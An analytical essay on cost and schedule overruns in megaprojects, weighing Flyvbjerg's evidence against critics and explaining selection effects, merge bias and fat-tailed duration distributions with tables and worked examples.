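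*What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) sums up the record of megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, as an "iron law": "over budget, over time, over and over again". In *Megaprojects*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Flyvbjerg reasoned that if one in ten is on budget, one in ten is on schedule and one in ten delivers its benefits, then about one in a thousand succeeds at all three. This multiplication is valid only if the three outcomes are independent, and they are not. Flyvbjerg himself estimated in 2005 that each year of delay adds 4.6 percentage points to the cost overrun of a transport project, so projects that finish on time are more likely to be on budget. The later count of 0.5%, or one in 200, is still very low, but it is five times the one-in-a-thousand estimate.

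The type of project matters a great deal. The table gives 11 of the 23 types that Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared in 2026.

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share with an overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Bridges | 61 | 26% | 21% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
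| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* includes an earlier version of the same data, in which 61% of solar projects came in on or under budget, compared with 3% of nuclear power plants and none of the Olympic Games.

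Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute the ranking to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, whereas engineers design much of a nuclear plant for its site. This explanation seems plausible to me only insofar as it fits the ranking, because their statistical test adds little. There is no accepted measure of modularity, so they classed the four project types with the smallest average overruns as modular, and then found that modular projects had smaller overruns than the rest (12% against 54%).

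Solar power also shows that cost overruns don't measure how fast a technology is getting cheaper. The cost of solar panels fell by about 90% in a decade, but a solar farm's overrun is the difference between its final cost and the estimate for that same farm. If the planners knew the current price of panels, the overrun would have been close to zero whether that price was falling quickly or slowly.

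An average across the whole database means even less, because it depends on the mix of projects. Nearly half of the 11,011 are information technology projects. The published figures imply an average overrun of about 51% with the IT projects and 31% without them. Barely more than half of all the projects went over budget, so the median project must have finished almost exactly on budget, and a minority with very large overruns pulled up the average. Flyvbjerg's often repeated "nine out of ten" therefore describes the transport projects in his first sample and does not hold for large projects in general.

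### Objections to the data

Outsiders cannot check these figures, because the list of projects is not public. Even the number of countries in the database is unclear. The review in strategy+business gives 136, while Gardner says more than 160 in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). Flyvbjerg and his co-authors say they would like to publish the data, but the organisations supplying it often insist on confidentiality. That is a reasonable excuse for any one project, but it means other researchers have to trust a group whose leader also owns a consulting company in the field.

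Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, the fiercest critics of the findings, called them "myths" and "fake news" in 2018. They argued that the 2002 sample was unrepresentative and that its early baseline inflated the overruns. They also complain in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* that policy-makers have accepted delusion and deception as the causes without enough evidence, when much of the extra cost may come from changes to what is being built.

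Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors agreed in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the sample was unrepresentative, and pointed out that the 2002 paper had said so. Their rule was to include every project with reliable data. They think the missing projects are worse than those in the sample, because organisations that keep good records probably also manage their projects better, and managers of projects that went badly have good reason to withhold the accounts.

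I would not rely heavily on this argument. Some of the data come from auditors' reports, and auditors tend to look hardest at projects in trouble, which would bias the sample the other way. The average cost overrun has also fallen as the sample has grown, from 20% to 15% for roads and from 45% to 39% for rail. I would not expect a fall if the first sample had mostly missed the worst cases, although the mix of countries and periods has also changed.

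Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted to measure overruns from the budget at the signing of the contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied, as Flyvbjerg had to the managers of the Great Belt link, that a later budget cannot show what the people approving a project knew. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had also called their 86% figure a canard. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that Love's own study of 58 Australian transport projects had measured from the contract and still found that 95% went over budget.

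Changes of scope are harder to dismiss. The builders of the Los Angeles Blue Line light railway added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so the city arguably bought a better railway than the one in the estimate. In the 2002 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work they know will be needed, because a cheaper project is easier to approve. Each explanation is probably right for some projects.

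### A different record from English roads

Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, avoided most of these disputes by using public data from the official evaluations of all 138 major road schemes completed in England between 2001 and 2016. He listed the schemes so that anyone could repeat the work. Like Flyvbjerg, he measured overruns against the estimate at the final decision to build. For the 134 schemes with cost data, the median overrun was 2.4% and the average was 10.4%.

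| | Completed 2001–2008 | Completed 2009–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes | 93 | 41 |
| Median cost overrun | 11% | −6% |
| Largest cost overrun | 228% | 31% |
| On or under budget | 33% | 61% |
| No more than 10% over budget | 47% | 88% |

Chapman and Flyvbjerg disagree less than their language suggests. Chapman's average cost overrun of 10% is not far below the 15% for roads in Flyvbjerg's database, and much of the apparent contrast arises because Chapman emphasises the median and Flyvbjerg the average. A study of 620 Norwegian road projects, which Chapman cites, also found a median overrun (2%) below the average (8%). The median is more useful for judging how a typical road will turn out, but a treasury that has to pay for all the roads needs the average.

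English roads are also an easy case because many of the schemes are small. Half cost £21 million or less, whereas the projects in the 2002 study cost $349 million on average. But even among the largest English schemes, the 11 forecast to cost at least £150 million, 10 cost less than forecast.

The improvement over time is the more important result because it contradicts the claim that forecasters never learn. Chapman credits better cost estimates, stricter approval and better management of the whole programme. The recession after 2008 may also have helped by making construction cheaper, and it is difficult to separate its effect from the effect of these changes with only 41 schemes in the later period.

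Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026), in *Do projects learn across space and time?*, found no such improvement in the Olympics. Between 1960 and 2024 the Games went over budget by an average of 159%, with no sustained change in the size or frequency of overruns, even though the events are largely the same every time. They attribute this to the Games moving between cities. A new committee organises each one and then disbands, and most of its experience is lost. By contrast, one agency and its direct predecessors built all the English roads. Two cases cannot prove that continuity reduces overruns, but the explanation fits both, and it would also account for the lack of a trend in a sample that mixed 20 countries. The Olympics also have a fixed opening date, so when something goes wrong, the organisers have to spend more because they cannot delay.

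### Whether an overrun means the project was a mistake

The James Webb Space Telescope went 450% over budget, but few astronomers would wish it had not been built. The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more to build than planned, and a later evaluation concluded that the British economy would have been better off without it. Alexander Budzier, one of Flyvbjerg's main co-authors, told the project managers' association PMI (2026) that leaders should stop assuming a project is succeeding because it is on time and on budget, and should ask what it contributes in the long term.

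In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating a project's difficulties can be useful, because planners also underestimate their ingenuity in overcoming them. If they foresaw only the difficulties, they would never start. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand. His best-known example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh that depended on local bamboo. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, and the managers had to find other sources of supply, which left the mill less dependent on any one of them.

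Unexpected benefits sometimes outweigh unexpected costs, but Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found in 2016 that they usually do not. They compared the two across a large sample of projects from Flyvbjerg's database and found that many projects cost more and delivered less than forecast. Transport projects show a similar pattern. Rail projects cost more than forecast and attracted fewer passengers, while roads attracted 9.5% more traffic than forecast but cost 20% more.

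Other scholars think the matter is still open. *The C-BA method* (Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that both patterns occur in real projects and that neither fully explains how people behave. The test counts only the benefits that planners had forecast. For transport projects this usually means traffic in the first full year, so the test would miss benefits that took longer to appear or that nobody had foreseen, and Hirschman was mainly interested in the unforeseen ones. Still, those who believe that such benefits regularly make up for the overruns would need more than a few anecdotes to show it.

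A project can also be worthwhile without the Hiding Hand, if it looked good enough at the start. In 2021 Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester studied 2,062 public investments in 104 countries (Conversable Economist, *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits*, 2021). They concluded that planners typically overestimate the benefit–cost ratio (the value of a project's benefits divided by its costs) by 50% to 200%, and that some projects should therefore never have started. The overestimates alone do not support the second conclusion, which also depends on how large the benefits were.

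Suppose two tram lines each have a forecast cost of 100 million and a life of 25 years. Planners expect benefits of 20 million a year from the first and 10 million a year from the second. Both then cost 40% more than planned and bring 20% less benefit. The results below discount future benefits at 4% a year and leave out running costs.

| | Busy line | Quiet line |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast benefits (millions) | 312 | 156 |
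| Forecast cost (millions) | 100 | 100 |
| Forecast benefit–cost ratio | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Actual benefits (millions) | 250 | 125 |
| Actual cost (millions) | 140 | 140 |
| Actual benefit–cost ratio | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The planners made the same errors on both lines and overestimated both ratios by 75%, but the busy line was still a good investment while the quiet one lost money.

In 2024 an economist ran simulations of this kind with the average cost and benefit errors from Flyvbjerg's data. The errors don't show the absolute size of the benefits, so he assumed that the expected first-year benefits were between 10% and 50% of the construction cost. He also varied the discount rate between 4% and 10%. In 87.5% of 1,000 simulated cases, the average project was worth more than it cost. For bus rapid transit, the type with the worst errors, the share was 51%, but the data included only six such projects.

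These percentages depend heavily on the assumed benefits. A project in the middle of both ranges would have a forecast benefit–cost ratio of about 3.5, which leaves plenty of room for error. The simulations also left out operating and maintenance costs. Large infrastructure projects may well have first-year benefits below 10% of their cost, and in that range the average project could easily lose money. The simulations show that a project can be worthwhile despite large forecast errors, but not how many of the real projects were worthwhile.

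The median benefit-cost ratio for Chapman's road schemes was 4.3 in the forecasts and 2.9 in the results, and two thirds of the schemes fell short of their forecast. Chapman saw no evidence of systematic bias in the planning, which is a reasonable conclusion about the later cost estimates but hard to reconcile with these ratios. Even so, the benefits at least equalled the costs in 93% of the schemes. The share of schemes whose benefits were lower than their costs rose from 4% in the earlier period to 14% in the later one, while the agency was getting better at keeping to its budgets.

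Even a project with a benefit-cost ratio above 1 may have been the wrong choice, because the money could have gone to a better one. If every planner overestimated by the same percentage, the best projects would still rank highest. But the errors vary widely, as Flyvbjerg pointed out in 2005, so a government choosing between two railways may well pick the one with the more inflated forecast. Suppose one has a forecast ratio of 3 and a true ratio of 1.5, while the other has a forecast ratio of 2.5 and a true ratio of 2.2. The government will build the first, and a later evaluation will correctly show that it was worth more than it cost, even though the second would have returned more for the money.

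## How incentives and selection favour plans that are too optimistic

The government in that example would build the worse of two railways because that railway's forecast was more inflated. This can happen even if everyone involved is a good judge of railways. The promoters of the winning line may have deliberately understated costs or overstated benefits to win approval, which is called strategic misrepresentation. Or both teams may have forecast honestly, and the government picked the line whose forecast happened to be too favourable. This selection effect produces overruns without any lying or wishful thinking.

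### Who gains from a low estimate

Suppose a city wants the state government to pay for a tunnel. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe such a project as a chain of people acting on behalf of others. Taxpayers rely on the state to spend their money well, the state relies on the city for its figures, and the city relies on consultants and builders. The people with the best information often have a reason to present it too favourably. The city is competing for limited funds and may lose them to another project if it gives an honest figure. The consultants want the city to hire them again, and the builders can bid low if they expect to recover the difference through later changes to the contract.

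The rewards of an optimistic plan also tend to come before its costs. Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors in 1987 that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Its share price more than tripled before the overruns emerged a year and a half later. Anyone who sold before then profited from the figure, whether or not the directors believed it.

Politicians face little risk of punishment for optimistic forecasts because a large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, while an election term is about four years. It is also hard to blame any one forecaster, because so many people contribute to a forecast. *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game*, an article on American urban railways, proposed that consultants whose forecasts missed by more than a set percentage should return their fees or, preferably,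 build and run the railway at the cost they had projected. Even honest consultants would hesitate to accept those terms, since their forecasts can also miss by a wide margin.

Some planners have understated costs because they believed a generous budget would encourage contractors to spend it. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* rejects this justification because a falsely low estimate also makes a project look better than its rivals, and building the wrong project may waste more than the tight budget saves.

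A low estimate only has to be believed until the project is too far along to stop. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, announced a low budget for the Sydney Opera House before an election, and construction started before the drawings were complete. According to Bob Carr, a later premier, Cahill told his people to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this". A 1960 law required parliament to approve every further 10% increase in the budget, but the cost kept rising.

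Projects can become just as hard to stop without someone like Cahill. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, describes how the Swedish government revises a twelve-year investment plan every four years and may drop any project that has become too expensive. It usually drops fewer than a handful, and often none. By then, towns and employers have made plans that depend on the promised road. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation the project needs also know that the government is unlikely to cancel it, so they can demand extras that raise the cost further.

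### Evidence of deliberate misstatement

The most direct evidence that incentives distort forecasts comes from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. Several told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated costs and raised its predicted passenger numbers to please a local politician. Forecasters can also inflate passenger numbers without crudely falsifying them. An article in the magazine TR News points out that an "objective" computer model will predict more passengers if the forecaster assumes that downtown employment will jump or that car ownership will grow slowly.

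Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi heard similar accounts in Britain. "You will often as a planner know the real costs," one planner told them, but said it was difficult to share them with politicians who knew that high costs reduced the chances of national funding. A project manager said that most decent consultants reject obviously bad projects but have an incentive to keep doubtful ones going.

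Documents can be stronger evidence because they do not depend on what people remember or choose to admit. The economist John Kain described how the Dallas transit agency used unrealistic forecasts to seek voters' approval for a 91-mile rail system. When its own analyses indicated that the $2.6 billion system would carry only slightly more riders than an unimproved bus service, the agency tried to conceal the analyses. After a citizens' group obtained their release, the agency published cost-effectiveness figures that still relied on the earlier, incorrect forecasts, but voters rejected the plan.

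These cases show that strategic misrepresentation happens, but not how often. Wachs suspected that the abuse was "nearly universal", but acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, object that a few admissions cannot show that lying is the main cause of forecasting errors. They also warn that the theory could become impossible to refute if researchers count an admission as proof of lying and a denial as another lie.

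Surveys cover more projects, though they rely on what respondents believe or are willing to say. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, respondents named deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause of inaccurate traffic figures in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. For *Forecasting inaccuracies*, Naess, Andersen and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed people involved in traffic forecasting and found signs of technical problems, manipulation and, to a lesser extent, optimism. Both surveys may understate optimism, because people cannot report a bias they are unaware of.

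*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* argues that promoters lied, mainly on the basis of a statistical inference. If the errors were honest, about as many projects should have come in under their estimates as over them, but 86% went over. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors also found no improvement over 70 years. They doubted that a whole profession could stay naively optimistic for so long, and concluded that promoters had learned that low estimates were rewarded. They acknowledged that this was not final proof, but their argument is weaker than they thought, because honest estimates can also produce errors that are nearly all in the same direction.

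### How choosing the cheapest project produces overruns

Suppose a government can build one of ten projects, each of which would actually cost 100. The estimators are honest, and their errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of the estimates lie between 80 and 120. The government picks the project with the lowest estimate.

On average, the lowest of ten such estimates falls 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

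expected winning estimate = 100 − 1.54 × 20 ≈ 69

average overrun = 100 ÷ 69 − 1 ≈ 44%

The 44% figure is the overrun in total costs relative to total estimates over many such choices. The average of the individual percentage overruns is closer to 50%, because very low estimates produce especially large percentages.

The overrun depends on how many projects compete and how imprecise the estimates are.

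| Projects to choose from | Average overrun, standard deviation 10 | Average overrun, standard deviation 20 | Chosen projects that go over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 13% | 75% |
| 3 | 9% | 20% | 88% |
| 5 | 13% | 30% | 97% |
| 10 | 18% | 44% | 99.9% |

Even if estimates were unbiased, always choosing the project with the lowest of three estimates would put 88% of the chosen projects over budget, about the same share as in the 2002 study. The overruns would also continue indefinitely, because the estimators would have no bias to correct. More precise estimates would reduce the overruns, though, so a lack of improvement over 70 years suggests that estimates did not become much more precise.

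The bias exists only in the estimates for the winning projects. A government that built all ten projects would expect to pay 1,000, the total of the estimates. A forecast for a whole programme can therefore be accurate even though nearly every project that wins a competition goes over budget.

Real projects differ in true cost, so a low estimate is partly a sign that the project is cheap. If true costs also had a standard deviation of 20 around a mean of 100, the winning estimate would average about 56 and the winner's true cost about 78. The government would get a project 22% cheaper than average but still go 39% over budget.

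Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved the general result. Let X be what a project is really worth and Y the forecast, with errors that average zero over all candidates, so that E(Y − X) = 0. If a higher forecast makes approval more likely, then

E(Y − X | approved) > 0

and the approved projects disappoint on average. The forecast need not decide the matter, as long as it has some influence. A stricter standard makes the disappointment larger, so a minister who responds to poor results by demanding a higher benefit–cost ratio will see forecasts miss by more, although the projects themselves will be better on average.

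Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated how large the effect of selection might be, using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent benefit–cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects had average cost overruns and overestimates of benefits of about 15%. With a standard deviation of 50%, both averages were about 30%. When the standard deviation was 40% and only one project in ten was selected, the average cost overrun was almost 40%.

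Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection could in principle account for nearly all of them. Whether it actually does so depends on how imprecise the estimates were, which Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume. If errors in the estimates varied about as much as the overruns in the 2002 study, selection as strict as in the main simulation would explain most of the average overrun for roads but less than half of the average for rail.

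Selection also matters less if governments ignore the estimates. Osland and Strand cite Norwegian research in which cost–benefit results had only marginal influence on road priorities, while local interests and a fair distribution between regions mattered more. But the same objection applies to deception, since planners gain little by inflating results that hardly affect the decision. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that expected cost nearly always matters because money is scarce, and that many ideas disappear before anyone publishes an estimate.

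### Whether the worst projects win

*Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) argues that promoters win funding by deliberately underestimating costs and overestimating benefits. Competition therefore favours the projects with the most misleading forecasts, and these turn out worst. Suppose one tunnel would cost 100 and its promoters say so, while another would cost 120 and its promoters claim 90. The second wins the funding and goes 33% over budget, and the honest promoters have a reason to understate their next estimate.

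The evidence does not show that the worst projects generally win. Osland and Strand point out that Flyvbjerg had no data on the projects that lost. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulations, projects chosen on very imprecise estimates were still much better on average than projects chosen at random. However, the simulated errors were unrelated to project quality. If promoters of weak projects exaggerate most, because they have the most to hide, selection could favour bad projects.

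Norwegian experience gives the formula little support. An evaluation of eight road projects found that five cost less and seven brought greater benefits than estimated. In Kristiansand, planners recommended a cheap road scheme, but the council preferred a more expensive one that was better for the urban environment, and the national authorities sided with the council. This is a small body of evidence from one country, and Osland and Strand acknowledge that misrepresentation has been a problem there too.

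### Telling delusion, deception and selection apart

Final costs alone are not enough to distinguish the three causes, but other evidence could be. Each column of the table assumes that there is only one cause.

| Evidence | Delusion | Deception | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost estimates for rejected projects | Too low | Too low | Slightly too high |
| Promoters' private estimates | As low as the public ones | Higher than the public ones | Same as the public ones |
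| Fresh estimates after approval | Still too low | Higher | Higher |

Rejected projects would provide the clearest test of selection, but nobody learns what they would have cost, so researchers would have to commission new estimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs only finished projects, though they did not run it on real outcomes. A good project can win approval with an accurate forecast, while a poor project usually needs an overly optimistic forecast, so selection should produce the largest overestimates among the projects that turn out worst. The result would still be ambiguous, because promoters of poor projects also have the most reason to lie, which could produce the same pattern.

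Private estimates provide evidence of both deception and delusion. The British planner knew that the budget was too low, and the Dallas agency had the unfavourable forecast in its files. But Kahneman's colleagues were far too optimistic even in their private estimates. These cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot show whether deception or delusion is more common.

The best evidence on later estimates comes from Sweden, where Eliasson found that estimates rose by nearly 60% on average between a project's first inclusion in the national plan and the point when it was ready to build. For the 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was only 4% above the estimate at the go-ahead, and the median difference was 1%. If estimators could not help being optimistic, their estimates should still have been too low at that stage. Because inclusion in the plan amounts to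 approval in practice, the pattern is consistent with both deception and selection, but also with later additions to the projects.

Eliasson doubts that the Swedish Transport Administration deceives anyone, because its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. Outside promoters have more opportunity to deceive, since the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it properly. Early estimates may also have been too low without any deception. The estimators seem to have given the most likely cost, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects go badly wrong. Costs rose by 20% or less in half of the projects, and the most common change was close to zero, but a minority became far more expensive.

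Comparing projects with different incentives doesn't conclusively show how much incentives matter. Rail projects typically compete for grants, while road money is usually allocated in blocks, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues think this partly explains why rail overruns are about twice as large. But stronger selection under competition and road builders' greater practice could also contribute to the difference. Interviews summarised in the American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* give more direct evidence about motives. They suggest that American transit forecasters had reason to overestimate passenger numbers between 1990 and 2003, when federal money was scarce, and that accountability has become more important since.

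External reviews of early estimates radically reduced overruns in Norway, according to a 2015 study that Eliasson cites. This shows that the overruns were partly avoidable, but it doesn't show what caused them, because a reviewer may correct a lie, an optimistic assumption or an honest mistake. Flyvbjerg emphasised misrepresentation in his earlier papers and optimism in more recent ones, but Eliasson finds little conclusive evidence that optimism is the main cause either.

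Eliasson argues that the cause matters little for policy, because governments should in any case reconsider projects when they get better estimates, and cancel those that no longer look worthwhile. But it matters a great deal for deciding whom to punish. Flyvbjerg has suggested suing forecasters for the most grossly misleading forecasts and perhaps sending a few to prison. In the example with ten projects, the forecaster on trial would be an honest one whose estimate happened to be the lowest.

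## How delays combine when a project has many steps

Planners usually break a large project into parts and estimate each one. Even without dishonesty, optimism or competition, the forecast for the whole project can still be badly wrong when every one of those estimates is sensible.

### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and fails if any one of them fails. If the steps are independent, the project's chance of success is

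0.9^10 ≈ 35%

The project will probably fail, even though each step looks safe on its own. For the project to have a 90% chance of succeeding, each step would need a chance of about 99%.

The steps of one project are rarely independent, since they share staff, managers and funding. Suppose half of all teams are strong and succeed at each step 98% of the time, while the other half are weak and succeed 82% of the time. The average is still 90% per step, but the share of projects that succeed is now

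½ × 0.98^10 + ½ × 0.82^10 ≈ 48%

If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success and a single cause decides them all, 90% of projects will succeed at every step. A team that attempts all ten steps will fail at one on average whether or not the steps are correlated, but correlation concentrates the failures in fewer projects.

A critic who multiplies ten rough probabilities can therefore make a plan look worse than it is. The critic should instead multiply each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. In the example, a team that has completed nine steps is probably strong, and its chance of completing the tenth is 95%. The same caution applies to any plan that depends on many conditions, including some plans for AI safety.

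A field in which several teams pursue the same result can be much more likely to achieve it than any one team is. If ten independent teams each have a 35% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65^10, or about 99%. The chance would be much lower if all ten relied on the same doubtful step.

### Parallel teams that must all finish

Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a large program consists of many tasks, some of them chained end to end, and that the chance of every task going well becomes "vanishingly small". The project can still finish on time when several tasks run late, because a task in a chain that finishes early can make up for one that finishes late.

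Teams working in parallel cannot compensate for each other in this way, because the next stage has to wait for the slowest. If five teams each have an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the next stage starts on time with a probability of only

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

Schedulers call this effect merge bias. MPUG, a community of people who use Microsoft's scheduling software, illustrates it with dice. Suppose two tasks each take from one to six days, with each duration equally likely, so that each task averages 3.5 days. Done one after the other, they take 7 days on average. Done in parallel, they are both finished after 4.5 days on average, a day later than a planner would expect from either task alone. With five parallel tasks, the average rises to 5.4 days. If two teams instead race to the same result, only the faster one has to finish, which takes 2.5 days on average.

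PERT, a long-established scheduling method, does not account for this effect because it calculates a project's duration from the longest path alone. PMI's *Project schedule risk analysis* advises against using PERT for any schedule with more than one parallel path, a category that includes almost every real schedule.

Some real schedules have far more than five paths. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging activities. Even if each had a 95% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 57 would be on time was only about 5%. The delivery was already five days behind schedule, and 3,920 activities remained in the whole schedule. A management review two months earlier had listed a single risk. Nobody had analysed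 the schedule for risk, because the contract did not require it.

Correlation between the teams' delays helps here too, because bad weather that delays all five teams holds up the project no more than bad weather that delays only the slowest. Slack before the merge point also helps. GAO recommends a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random duration for every activity, calculates the finish date, and repeats this many times to see how often the project would be late.

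### Skewed durations

A task planned for one week can finish at most a week early, but it can finish any number of weeks late. In *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019), the programmer Erik Bernhardsson models this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Taking twice the median is then exactly as likely as taking half of it. If the median is 1 and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is also 1, the mean is

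e^(σ²/2) = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65

A developer who always estimates a task's median duration will finish early as often as late, and may seem perfectly calibrated. But a manager can't add up these estimates to forecast the whole project, because medians don't add the way means do. If ten tasks each have a median of 1 week and a mean of 1.65 weeks, their medians total 10 weeks, but the tasks take 16.5 weeks on average.

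If the tasks vary independently, the project overruns its 10-week plan about seven times in eight. If a common cause lengthens or shortens all the tasks together, the project overruns only half the time, but its average duration is still 16.5 weeks because the overruns are much longer.

The gap between median and mean grows quickly with uncertainty, as Bernhardsson's figures for a single task show.

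| σ | Median | Mean | Exceeded 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 10.24 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.39 | 104.87 |

Bernhardsson also adds up seven tasks, three with a σ of 0.5, three with a σ of 1 and one with a σ of 2. Their medians total 7 and their means total 15.7, and the one very uncertain task accounts for nearly half of the mean total. A planner with limited time would do better to investigate that task than to refine the estimates for the other six.

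### What records of software tasks show

In a set of software estimates, Bernhardsson found that the median ratio of actual to estimated time was 1 and the mean was 1.81. But the mean ratio is a poor estimate of the overrun in total time, because it gives a one-hour job that takes five hours the same weight as a 100-hour job that takes 500.

Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, studied about 10,000 estimates that 22 developers at one company made over ten years. These may even be the data Bernhardsson used, since his had an odd spike at seven hours, which was the length of the company's working day. Jones and Cullum fitted the equation

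actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, and tasks estimated at 100 hours took 63. *The CESAW dataset* (2021) reports a similar equation for 61,817 other software tasks: actual minutes = 1.5 × (estimated minutes)^0.85. By that equation, tasks typically took less time than planned if they were estimated at more than about 15 minutes.

This seems to contradict the finding that people underestimate long jobs, but part of the difference comes from how the tasks are sorted. Many tasks with high estimates were overestimated by mistake, just as the lowest of ten bids is usually too low. Sorting the same tasks by how long they actually took would make the long ones look more underestimated. Incentives may matter too. Jones suggests that developers who are not bidding for work can play safe with a high estimate and get credit for beating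 it. More practice did not noticeably improve the developers' estimates.

In the CESAW data, direct work on project tasks took about 15% of the working week. A team that assumed 30% would need twice as many weeks as planned, even if it had estimated the hours for every task correctly.

### When a late project can be expected to become later

A lognormal task has a mean well above its median, but very long durations are still rare. With a fat tail, extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law, in which the chance that a project lasts longer than t is

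P(T > t) = t^(−a)

where t is measured in units of the shortest possible duration. A smaller exponent a means a fatter tail. Of the projects still unfinished at time t, a share (t/s)^a will still be unfinished at some later time s. Adding up these shares over all later times gives the average time remaining:

expected remaining time = t ÷ (a − 1), for a > 1

With a = 2, a project that has already taken three years can be expected to take three more, and if it is still unfinished after six, another six. Cook describes this in *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* as the finish line moving away. The expected time remaining grows even though the work itself has not, because the easy projects have finished by then and one that is still running is probably a hard one.

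The table compares three kinds of project that all take 10 months on average. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 2 months, the lognormal has σ = 1, and the Pareto has a = 2.

| Months elapsed without finishing | Expected months left: bell curve | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 10 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 14.0 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 16.4 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 23.4 | 40 |

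If project durations follow a thin-tailed bell curve, the expected time remaining shrinks with every month that passes. The lognormal and Pareto distributions produce forecasts similar to each other until a project is very late. A manager whose 10-month project is still running after 14 months therefore does not need to know which of the two is correct, but someone insuring against the worst cases does.

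Cook adds that the formula applies only to someone who knows nothing except how long the project has been running. A manager who can see that nine of ten modules work should use that information instead. She may also be able to prevent the longest delays by dropping a troublesome feature.

### The tail of IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of this question, covers 5,392 information technology projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half were from US government agencies and the rest from companies. For the 4,677 with both an estimated and an actual cost, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. The worst overrun was on a small customisation budgeted at $1,500, which cost about $425,000, or 280 times as much.

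Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the 495 projects, about 11% of the 4,677, that cost more than twice their estimate. (The paper gives 26.5%, which may be their share of the projects that went over budget.) The power law's exponent, α, describes the density of the distribution and is one higher than the a in the formula above.

| | Cost | Effort | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4,677 | 158 | 962 |
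| Power law starts at a ratio of | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| α | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| a | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

According to the fitted cost curve, about one in eight projects that cost more than double their estimate would cost more than ten times the estimate. The share in the data was slightly higher. If costs followed a bell curve, overruns that large would almost never occur.

Schedules have a thinner tail than costs, but it is still fat. Suppose an IT project with a 12-month plan is still unfinished after 18 months. With an a of 2.3, the expected time remaining is 18 ÷ 1.3, or about 14 months. Half of such projects would finish within about 6 more months, but a few very long ones raise the average.

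### Doubts about the power law

The power-law exponent for costs depends heavily on where the tail is assumed to start. It is 3.2 if the fit includes every project that went over budget, 2.3 if it includes only those that cost more than twice their budget, and below 2 for cut-offs between about 7 and 19 times the budget. A true power law would have the same exponent throughout. The statistical tests did not reject a power law, but that does not confirm one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fitted better than a lognormal, but they compared the two on all projects that went over budget, including those below the point where they say the power law starts.

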